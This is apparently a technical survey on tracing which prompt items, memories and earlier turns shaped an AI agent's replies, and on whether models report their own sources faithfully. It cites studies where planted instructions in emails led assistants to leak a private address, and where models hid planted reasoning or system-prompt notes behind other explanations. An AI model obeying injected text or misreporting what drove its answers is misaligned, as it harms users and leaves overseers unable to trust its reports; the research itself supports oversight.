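A recorded run can show that the shop's agent received item 2 and then declined to name a refund date. To find out whether the item made the difference, someone has to take it out of the prompt and run the model again. Researchers call this test leave-one-out. Let N be the set of items in the prompt, and let v(S) be the chance of a particular result when the prompt contains only the items in the set S. For item 2, the result could be a compliant reply, meaning one that doesn't promise a date. The influence of item i is then:

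LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

Here N∖{i} is the full set without item i. The rest of the input stays the same.

Testing whether an item changed the output takes multiple runs with the item and multiple runs without it, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose the agent does what the item says in 90% of runs with it and 80% of runs without it. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the effect. With 500 runs of each, it falls to about 2 points.

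Answering this question also requires deciding what counts as a different output, since two replies that share no sentence can both be refusals to name a date. *ConMem* (2026), a method for finding stored memories that distort a model's answers, generates one answer with a memory and one without. A judge that doesn't know which answer had the memory picks the better one. A separate assessment rates the memory's effect as neutral if the model made no real use of it, so that an answer that happens to be worse doesn't count against the memory.

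### Duplicate items

Items 2 and 3 are nearly the same rule, which makes leave-one-out misleading. Suppose the chances of a compliant reply are:

| Items in the prompt | Chance of a compliant reply |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Item 2 only | 0.9 |
| Item 3 only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

For item 2, leave-one-out gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and item 3 gets zero for the same reason. Each zero is correct in that the shop could delete either item alone without lowering compliance. But an operator who deleted both because each scored zero would cut compliance from 0.9 to 0.2.

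The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among those who contributed to it. To calculate it, add the items to the prompt one at a time in every possible order, note how much each item changes the result when it goes in, and average those changes. Two items have two orders:

- If item 2 goes in first, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.9 and so adds 0.7. Item 3 then adds nothing.
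- If item 3 goes in first, it adds 0.7 and item 2 adds nothing.

Each item averages (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35, and the two shares add up to the 0.7 that the pair contributes together. For n items, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out item i, and |S| is the number of items in S. The factorial term is the share of orders in which exactly the items in S come before item i. With two items, this share is one half for each possible set.

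Leave-one-out can miss contributions even without duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of three agents working together, with reference scores of 3, 11 and 0. Their leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0, because some of the credit depended on how the agents' work combined.

Redundancy is also common in ordinary retrieved text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four attribution methods on cybersecurity questions, each with six supporting passages. With the model Qwen3-32B, a method's top-ranked passage alone recovered 56 to 86% of the accuracy gained from all six. Removing that passage lost only 5 to 25% of the gain, since the other five contained much of the same information.

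Shapley values have drawbacks of their own. Five items have 32 possible subsets and 20 items have over a million, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of orders, and an exact audit of a whole rule file is out of reach. Duplicates also dilute one another's shares. If the shop had ten copies of item 2, each would score 0.07 and might look unimportant. (Averaged over many tasks, Shapley values can measure an item's value instead of its influence on one reply.)

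For the shop, the simplest solution is to delete items 2 and 3 together, which shows the full drop of 0.7. The operator first has to identify them as duplicates, probably by running an embedding search of the store.

### Deleting random parts of the context

Leave-one-out becomes expensive when the context has hundreds of parts. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a cheaper method that tests many parts at once:

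1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences, and keep the response that the model has already written.
2. Delete a random selection of parts, with each part having a 50% chance of deletion. Compute the probability p that the model would produce the same response from what remains. Do this 32 times with different selections.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, which suits a linear model better.
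4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which parts were present:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it wasn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the part's score. The fitting technique, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, because a sentence in a response usually depends on only a few parts of the context.

With 32 extra model calls, attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as the original response. The calls can run in parallel, and the same 32 can be used to attribute every sentence in the response. In one of the researchers' examples, the context had 98 sentences, so leave-one-out would have needed 98 calls, one for each deleted sentence. The saving disappears for short lists. The shop's first prompt contained five items, so 32 calls would cover every possible subset of them.

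Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions and news summaries with two small models. With 32 deletions, ContextCite predicted the effects of removing text at least as well as the alternatives, including leave-one-out. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, it gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

A linear model can't represent a case in which either of two items is enough. Fitting one to the four chances in the table for items 2 and 3, without LASSO's penalty, gives each item a weight of 1.79, so the two share the credit equally, as they do under the Shapley value. But the model predicts chances of 0.38 with neither item, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both, while the table gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest holding out a few deletions to check the fitted model's predictions.

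Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. If an item reads "This limit doesn't apply to gift cards" and the test removes the item before it, the model may take "this limit" to mean something else.

### Getting the scores with fewer calls

*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing computation from earlier calls, substituting a smaller model for the original, and testing large blocks of text before the sentences inside them.

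Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed how to estimate every leave-one-out value with a number of evaluations that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Their method gives each part of the prompt a setting between 0 (fully present) and 1 (masked from the model). It measures how the output's log-probability responds to small random changes in all the settings at once, including the curvature of the response, and extrapolates to what would happen if a single setting went to 1. For a permitted error of ε, the number of evaluations is proportional to:

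√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the permitted error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Each evaluation also computes derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary call. Liaw and colleagues proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-order terms in the extrapolation to shrink quickly. Evidence that real models satisfy it is limited so far. Liaw and colleagues tested a model with one billion parameters on a prompt of 12 passages, only one of which answered the question. They calculated that passage's value exactly and estimated the other 11. The terms did shrink over the four orders they measured, but they call the experiment minimal and note that 12 ordinary deletions might be faster. A better estimate of leave-one-out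 also doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, so items 2 and 3 would still score zero.

Other methods use attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. The model already computes these weights while writing a response. It has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and averaging the weights across heads is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, the average did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

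*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead learns how much each head reveals about influence. The method, AT2, scores a part s of the context as:

score(s) = Σ θ_h a_h(s)

Here a_h(s) is the attention weight that head h gives to s, and θ_h is a coefficient for that head. The researchers chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects of random deletions on 2,000 training examples. With 32 deletions per example, this took 64,000 runs, but an operator needs to do it only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half as long as a single run. AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from fitting a separate linear model to each response.

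### Tracing influence through earlier turns

An item can affect a reply through text the model wrote earlier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that correctly gives a person's birth year as 1990 and then adds that he is 34. ContextCite can trace the birth year to the context but may find no source for the age, because the model worked it out from its own previous sentence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by scoring the influence of both the prompt and the model's own earlier text. They then multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt. If a reply's third sentence depends 60% on its second, and the second depends 50% on item 2, that path gives item 2 a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Tracing these paths made several existing methods more accurate, with average gains of up to 40%. But the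 calculation sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that an item made part of a reply less likely.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, apply the same idea to whole conversations. In their example, an airline's agent tells a customer that her travel insurance will provide a full refund. A method that scores all the earlier turns in a single pass picks the turn just before, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. Tokengeist instead works backwards:

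1. Score the earlier turns with an existing method, such as average attention or AT2, and keep the top three.
2. If one of them is a user message or system prompt, stop there, because the model didn't write it.
3. If it is a tool result, go to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
4. If it is one of the agent's own turns, score the turns before it in the same way.

In the airline conversation, this leads to the turn in which the agent decided the customer was eligible, and from there to her message about her health and a tool result listing her insurance. The search goes back at most eight steps and then discards the weaker links.

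Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, with labels showing which earlier turns each passage drew on. The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the benchmark's two parts. ConFETTI covers tasks such as travel and banking, and TauBench covers airline and retail support. The link score combines the share of predicted links between turns that were right with the share of labelled links that the method found.

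| Conversations and scoring method | Original sources found: single pass | With Tokengeist | Link score: single pass | With Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, average attention | 34.6% | 94.1% | 39.5 | 73.0 |
| ConFETTI, AT2 | 44.8% | 93.0% | 40.7 | 73.4 |
| TauBench, average attention | 16.0% | 88.5% | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| TauBench, AT2 | 23.3% | 89.3% | 19.1 | 62.8 |

Tracing back with average attention raised the share of sources found from 11–38% to 82–94% across the four models tested. Tracing back took about 0.6 seconds per passage on ConFETTI, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass. ContextCite also works as the scoring method, but with 64 deletions per step it took 23 seconds on ConFETTI and 70 seconds on TauBench.

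These gains show that Tokengeist is good at finding where information came from, which isn't quite the same as finding what influenced the output. Language models produced the labels, with people checking a sample, and nobody deleted the labelled sources to see whether the responses changed. The method also treats a whole turn as one source, so if all the shop's items are in the system prompt, it traces a response to the prompt but not to a particular item. Tokengeist does record which text within a turn scored highest, but with average attention on Qwen2.5-7B, that text matched the labelled text much less well, with overlap scores of 48 on ConFETTI and 36 on TauBench.

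Even so, tracing backwards could help with guidance that the host has cleared. In call 4 of the shop's conversation, item 2 can affect the reply only through the agent's earlier statement about refund dates, so removing items from call 4 can't reveal item 2's effect. A trace could go from the new reply to that statement, and from there to item 2, if the operator had saved the earlier call's full input.

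### Guidance the model would have followed anyway

Removing an item takes its text out of the prompt but leaves what the model learned in training. If training had already made the shop's model cautious about dates, it might follow the rule 88% of the time without either item 2 or item 3, and 90% of the time with both. Removing both would then lower compliance by only 2 points, even though the replies follow the rule closely.

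Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents and comparing each model's attributions before and after. For each question, three of the six passages came from those documents and three from documents the model hadn't trained on. Scores based on the response's probability tended to fall after training. The methods also ranked the passages differently, with an agreement of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This is low, since two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33.

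The scores also didn't show which passages the model already knew. When Trinh and colleagues used them to separate passages in the training documents from passages new to the model, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can therefore mean that an item is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content.

Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure, because a passage supports an answer whether or not the model already knows it. But a lower score can be correct if the question is only whether the output would change, because a passage the model already knows makes less difference. Deleting item 2 on that evidence alone would still be a mistake. A replacement model might be less cautious, and even the current one might give in when a customer asks for a date three times. The shop would learn more from running the removal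 test on conversations like that than on easy ones. The experiment also used facts, so it doesn't show how much models already follow the rules that businesses typically write.

### Testing one action at a time

With agents, a removal test can change more than one reply. If the shop removes item 1, the agent may not ask for the order number. The customer then doesn't send it, the agent doesn't look up the order, and the host never selects item 4. A difference in the final outcome would reflect both the removal of item 1 and everything that changed afterwards, including chance differences in what the customer writes.

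Researchers can measure the consequences of a change by letting the changed run continue. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tests whether a memory inserted into a web agent changes an action, whether the change persists, and whether the agent can recover from a harmful one. It varies when the memory is available: only at the first decision, at every decision, or only after the first few actions. It also compares each memory with one from the same website about a different task, which helps separate the effect of the advice from the effect of adding any text.

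Researchers usually measure an item's influence on a particular action by holding the history fixed. *DriftGuard* (2026), which looks for memories that push an agent off course, restores the agent, its tools and its environment to the same saved state. It then runs the agent with the original memory and with a neutralised version, using the same random seed. It compares only the first action in each run, repeats the pair of runs three times and takes the majority result.

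If the model's probabilities are available, researchers don't need to run the agent again. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a recorded run and calculate how likely the model was to take the action it took, given different parts of the history. They first add the components one at a time, as described earlier, to find the ones that most raise the action's probability. Duplicates can mislead this step. If items 2 and 3 arrived in separate messages, the whole effect would be attributed to whichever came first.

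Qian and colleagues then score each sentence s in the most influential components:

Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H)

Here a is the action and H is the history up to and including that component. Drop measures whether the action needs the sentence, and Hold measures whether the sentence is enough without the rest. The final score is their sum, which handles duplicates better. If the conversation stays in place for both measurements, the shop's numbers give item 2 a Drop of 0 and a Hold of log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0. An irrelevant item also has a Drop of 0, but its Hold is log 0.2 − log 0.9 = −1.5, so it ranks below items 2 and 3.

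The researchers tried the framework on eight runs they had designed, with Llama-3.1-70B as the agent. In one, a family finance assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The scores pointed to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped him earn $800. In another, an assistant disclosed a private address, and the highest-scoring sentence was a malicious instruction in an email it had read. The framework also explained reasonable behaviour. When a delivery agent moved a parcel from the front door to the garage, the top-scoring entries recorded heavy rain and a high risk level.

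To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time with the combined Drop and Hold score, and 81% of the time with either leave-one-out or ContextCite. That difference may not mean much because there were only eight runs. The comparison also measures agreement with people's judgments, which can be wrong about what caused an action.

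Holding the history fixed can hide an item's influence if the history includes the agent's reasoning about the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to tidy log files without moving locked ones. It used 114 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote its own reasoning for each version, it moved the file in 45 of the unlocked versions and none of the locked ones. Given the locked version with the reasoning from the unlocked one, it moved the file in 43. The action depended almost entirely on the reasoning, even when the history contradicted it. A test of item 4 should therefore delete the agent's reasoning about the refund along with the item, and let the agent reason again.

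### What access each method needs

Many of these methods need information that commercial providers don't supply.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of attributing one response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out by rerunning | Text only | Repeated runs with all items and without each one |
| Shapley values by rerunning | Text only | Repeated runs for up to 2ⁿ sets of n items |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given response | 32 calls |
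| Drop and Hold | Probability of a given action | One call per component, then two per sentence |
| Sketching | Gradients and control of attention | Set by the permitted error, not the prompt's length |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one call, after 64,000 for training |
| Tokengeist | A transcript and a method for scoring turns | About three to four single passes with average attention |

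*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that models available only through an API typically don't expose attention weights or the probability of a response the user supplies. An operator can have an open model read the transcript in place of the original model. Tang and colleagues did this for all their main TauBench results, using small open models to analyse conversations written by GPT-4.1. The ranking of methods was the same when the small models analysed their own text. But a substitute model may have learned different habits, so it is a poor guide to whether the shop's own model would have promised a date without item 2.

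The shop can answer that question by counting replies. If it generated 100 replies for each of the four combinations of items 2 and 3, the difference in rates between any two combinations would have a standard error of at most about 0.07. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 0.2 from one of 0.9, and the shop needs only the text of the replies.

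## Can the model say which guidance it relied on?

The most direct way to find out which guidance shaped a reply is to ask the model, which is called self-attribution. The shop could tell its agent to end each reply with the numbers of the items it relied on, and have the host remove that line before the customer sees it. This adds only a few tokens to the reply and needs no second run, and anyone on the staff can read the result.

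Some products already prompt their models for such statements. *Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex is told to cite the memory files and lines it uses. Software counts the citations. Memories with higher counts rank higher when the system next consolidates its store, and those with few or no citations gradually drop out. Like the helpful and harmful marks in an ACE playbook, these counts are only as accurate as the model's account of what it used. ChatGPT also shows users which saved memories and other context shaped a reply, but VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reports that the list is incomplete, so users can't tell whether an unlisted memory affected the reply.

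### What would make a citation true

A source can support an answer without having caused it, so a citation that is correct in the ordinary sense can still mislead someone who wants to know what caused the answer. Suppose a customer suggests an answer and the model gives the same one. This independently confirms her suggestion only if the model would have given that answer anyway. If the model cites her suggestion in either case, she can't tell whether it would have. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore count a model's statement about what it used as accurate only if it names a piece of information when the answer depends on it and leaves it out otherwise.

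They test for dependence by taking the information away:

1. The model answers a question once with a piece of information that points to a known answer.
2. It answers the same question four times without that information.
3. The information is influential if the first answer matches the one it points to and at most one of the four others does. It is non-influential if the first answer doesn't match, or if at least three of the others do. If exactly two match, the researchers leave the case out.

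In the shop example, item 4 points to handing the customer to a human. If the agent does this with item 4 in its prompt but in none of four runs without it, the agent should name item 4 as guidance it relied on. If the agent also hands her over in all four runs without item 4, it should not name that item.

Zhou and colleagues score models by balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of influential pieces named + share of non-influential pieces not named)

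A model that names everything, names nothing or guesses at random scores 0.50.

This standard has the same problem with duplicates as leave-one-out. Under it, an agent that named both item 2 and item 3 would make two errors, even though the pair decided its reply. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that detecting information that matters only in combination would require testing combinations.

### What current models say

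Zhou and colleagues gave eleven commercial models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They presented each question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." In the prompt, they told the model to end with a line that began "RELIED ON", followed by the information its answer depended on or the word "none".

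Nine of the eleven models named the user's suggestion in 1 to 31% of the cases where it was influential. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 10% and GPT-6.1-Sol in 17%. The other two models named it more often, but they also named it when it had made no difference. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of non-influential ones, and GPT-5.5 named 55% and 23%. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

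The models followed the format, with a readable line in at least 98.9% of each model's responses. They rarely mentioned the influence elsewhere in the response either. However, they followed wrong suggestions on only 0.6 to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8% of questions about misconceptions, so each model's rate is based on between 126 and 396 cases where a suggestion influenced the answer.

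### Training a model to name its sources

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models with a method called CREDIT. The model first answers questions that come with extra information and ends each response by stating what it relied on. The researchers use four answers produced without the information to measure whether it was influential. They replace the final statement with a correct one, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

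The training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives the results for user suggestions on 105 new trivia questions.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Influential suggestions left out, before | After | Non-influential suggestions named, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
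| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

A much simpler method, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, scores between 0.76 and 0.89, mainly because models rarely match a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. But when the answer and the suggestion agree, this rule can't distinguish answers the suggestion influenced from those it didn't, which is when a user most needs to know. On those answers it scores 0.50 by definition, while training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

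The gain depended on training the final statement with correct labels. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels between examples, and 0.51 when they skipped training and explained the removal criterion in the prompt. When they used an earlier method that trains the model to mention an influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final statement stayed at 0.50.

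Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap. They inserted a word or phrase into a question, such as "secretly" in a story about a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and checked whether the model's answer changed. Models fine-tuned to predict which insertions would change their answers became good at it, but still didn't mention those insertions when explaining their answers. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed the answer, which raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66. So an operator who wants reliable citations in replies can't assume that better reasoning or better self-prediction will produce them.

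CREDIT's training also helped with some kinds of information that weren't in the training data. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when a tag attached to the question contained an answer, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be a professor in the field. On science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer, the untrained model credited the passage in 98% of influential cases and 65% of non-influential ones. After training, it credited the passage in 86 to 92% of influential cases and 21 to 38% of non-influential ones, depending on the training run.

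In most of the remaining errors, the model confused agreeing with information and relying on it. In 139 of the 142 cases where it wrongly claimed to have relied on information, its answer agreed with that information. When it failed to credit information it had used, it most often presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. For example, a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model answered "J.R. Ewing" and claimed to have relied on nothing, though it answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs without the suggestion.

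A model's reasoning can be more accurate than its final statement of which guidance it used. In one run, the model attributed its answer to the correct tag in its reasoning but wrote "none" on the final line. When the reasoning included a draft of the statement, the final line contradicted the draft 2% of the time before training and 26% after. An overseer who can read the reasoning should therefore compare it with the final statement.

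### Notes in the system prompt

The training failed for notes in the system prompt, where the shop would normally put its guidance. When a note presented an answer as the key for the session, "for grading only", Qwen3-8B scored 0.62 before training and 0.63 after. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The trained Qwen3-8B failed to name 72% of influential notes, compared with 17% of influential user suggestions.

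A model might avoid mentioning a note marked for grading, so Zhou and colleagues also tried a neutral one: "Context: the answer to the user's question is X". When this note was wrong, the untrained model answered correctly only 5% of the time and the trained model 1%, so both almost always followed it. But the trained model named the note in 2% of the cases where the note influenced its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.51, down from 0.58 before training.

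This may be partly because the instruction asked for information given "by the user, or in documents or passages". But when the researchers added the system prompt to that list, the trained model still named only 34 to 37% of influential answer-key notes.

The other explanations are conjecture. None of the training examples had information in the system prompt, and the model may have learned to write "none" for any source it hadn't practised naming. Similarly, when the researchers trained it on user suggestions alone, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool output was influential. A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model improved on tags and claimed expertise without practising those either. Both were in the user's message, so the model may have learned to look for sources only there. It may also have learned in its original training to follow the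 system prompt without mentioning it, as developers often want. Training on system-prompt notes would help decide between these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues haven't tried it.

Larger models do name such notes. The researchers gave the neutral note to eight of the commercial models, without training them, on 105 questions. The table compares how often each model named the note with how often it named user suggestions on the larger set of questions.

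| Model | Suggestion named when influential | When non-influential | Neutral note named when influential | When non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 80% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 56% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 94% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 98% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 35% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
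| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 100% | 96% |

So not every model fails on system-prompt notes, and Claude Sonnet 5's balanced accuracy of 0.84 is respectable. But most of these models also named the note in many cases where they would have given the same answer without it. If the shop's agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, staff would learn little from a mention of item 4 except that it was in the prompt, which they could already see in the retrieval log.

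The wording of the note also mattered. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never named the answer-key version in their combined 22 influential cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 92% of 40 influential cases and in none of the others. All these notes supplied the answer to a question. A rule such as "Never promise a refund date" works differently, so models could be better or worse at naming it.

### Choosing the part that mattered most

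A shop's prompt contains several items, so the agent has to say which mattered. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) run a similar test in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They divide a prompt into three components, remove each in turn and measure how often the model's answer changes. They also show the model the full prompt and ask which component's removal would change its answer most.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to calculate how many hours two people would need for a 360-piece puzzle, but the prompt also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculated one. The model ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five runs. Removing the instruction never changed the answer. Removing the request for hours changed it every time, usually to 60, because the model then answered in minutes. But when the researchers asked which part of the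 prompt mattered most, the model chose the instruction to give a smaller number.

The model picked the text that looked most like a rule, even though it had not followed that text. An agent asked which stored guidance it relied on might make the same mistake, naming "Never promise a refund date" because it is the most forceful item in the prompt.

Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.81 on this task. High scores are easier to reach than they appear, because components can tie and the benchmark accepts any of the tied ones. To correct for easy questions, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple predictor that always gives the most common answer. After this correction, the best of 18 models averaged only 0.147 across nine kinds of questions about its own behaviour.

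Models can also be wrong about whether a note would affect them at all. In another of the benchmark's questions, the correct answer was 623 pounds. Adding a note with a slightly wrong weight changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When the researchers showed each model the prompt with and without the note, each predicted that its answer would stay the same because it would calculate the weight itself.

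### Reasoning that the model didn't write

Guidance can also affect a reply through the agent's earlier reasoning, and the model's explanation may leave that out too. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests to which the models nearly always gave one particular answer, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. They then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning that told it to leave Einstein out and gave a reason, and afterwards asked why he was missing. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

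| Model | Still gave the usual answer: extreme reason | Mentioned the extreme reason when asked | Still gave the usual answer: plausible reason | Mentioned the plausible reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without planted text, each model gave the usual answer more than 99% of the time, so the planted sentences changed the lists. But the models usually gave other reasons for leaving that answer out, such as covering a wider range of fields.

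The true rates of disclosure may be somewhat higher. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question after each of the 30,000 planted runs, which would include those where the model had listed Einstein anyway. They also counted an answer only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. They found that activity inside Qwen3-8B during these explanations correlated with patterns associated with flattery, by up to 0.56, but that doesn't establish that the model was hiding anything.

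All three models mentioned plausible reasons more often than extreme ones. If the same holds for stored guidance, an agent would be least likely to name the items an overseer would most want to find, such as an instruction to discourage valid refund claims.

In a small case study, the instruction's placement also changed how a model explained the omission. The model attributed the omission to the user when the instruction was in the user's message, and treated it as its own decision when the instruction was in its own reasoning. If staff asked the shop's agent why it still wouldn't name a refund date after the host had cleared item 2, the agent might well give a reason of its own.

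### Using self-reports to decide what to check

Self-reports do contain some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will leave a company. They measured the gain as:

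NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

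That last result suggests that models have information about themselves that an observer lacks, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind. In their tests, a trained Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself did. The earlier study asked for explanations, which can describe how a model weighs several factors, whereas Zeng and colleagues asked about the effect of particular edits.

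Between 5 and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models into giving the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

A shop can therefore use self-attribution to choose which replies to test. If the agent names item 4 when it hands over a customer, staff can remove item 4 and run that call again. Zhou and colleagues found that a single answer generated without the information reproduced their labels, which were based on four such answers, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. They call this figure optimistic because the single answer was one of the four. For comparison, the trained models' own statements about user suggestions scored between 0.85 and 0.90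 on the 105 trivia questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions against relying on single runs because explanations, like answers, can vary between runs.

Staff should also test some replies in which the agent named no guidance, because checking only the named items would never reveal guidance it relied on but left out. If the list is long, they could remove half the items at a time to narrow the search.

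Training might make the statements more useful, but it would have to include guidance like the shop's, in the place where the host puts it, and prompts with several items. When Zhou and colleagues put two conflicting pieces of information in one prompt, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.75, up from 0.64 before training. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained model named it less than a tenth of the time.

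An agent may not act on its guidance even when it describes that guidance correctly. For example, it can report that two files conflict and still follow the outdated one. If the shop ranked its items by how often the agent cited them, as Codex does with memories, the shop could lose item 2 because the agent rarely mentions it, even if the rule prevents a rash promise every day.

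## Can records of success and failure show which guidance is worth keeping?

An operator who doesn't want to depend on the agent's own account can instead use the retrieval log to keep the items that go with success and drop the ones that go with failure. But each outcome applies to the whole task, so it doesn't show which items helped. In the lamp conversation, the host delivered all six of the shop's items at some point. If the customer left satisfied, any of the six could have helped. Researchers call the problem of dividing the credit among them credit assignment.

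### Counting successes

The simplest method gives each item two counters. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, calls the resulting score Memory Worth. If every delivered item gets equal weight, it is:

worth = successes with the item / (successes with the item + failures with the item)

Unlike ACE's counters, which record a model's opinion of each entry, these counters record only outcomes. Keeping both counts matters because 80 successes and 20 failures are much better evidence than 8 and 2, although both give a success rate of 0.8.

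The method works well under ideal conditions. Simsek simulated a store of 100 memories, each with a known usefulness, and delivered eight at random for each task. After 10,000 tasks, the ranking by Memory Worth had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

Real systems don't deliver items at random. In another simulation, Simsek always delivered a useful memory (usefulness 0.90) together with a nearly useless one (0.05), and both ended up with a score of about 0.49. When the useful memory appeared without the other in 10% of tasks, the scores were still 0.496 and 0.490. A clear gap opened only at about 30%, though that figure depends on the simulation's settings. The problem also appeared with real text and an ordinary embedding search, which kept retrieving two notes together because their wording was similar. A note on reversing a Python list and a note on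 other list methods, which didn't help with reversing, both scored 0.77 after 3,000 tasks.

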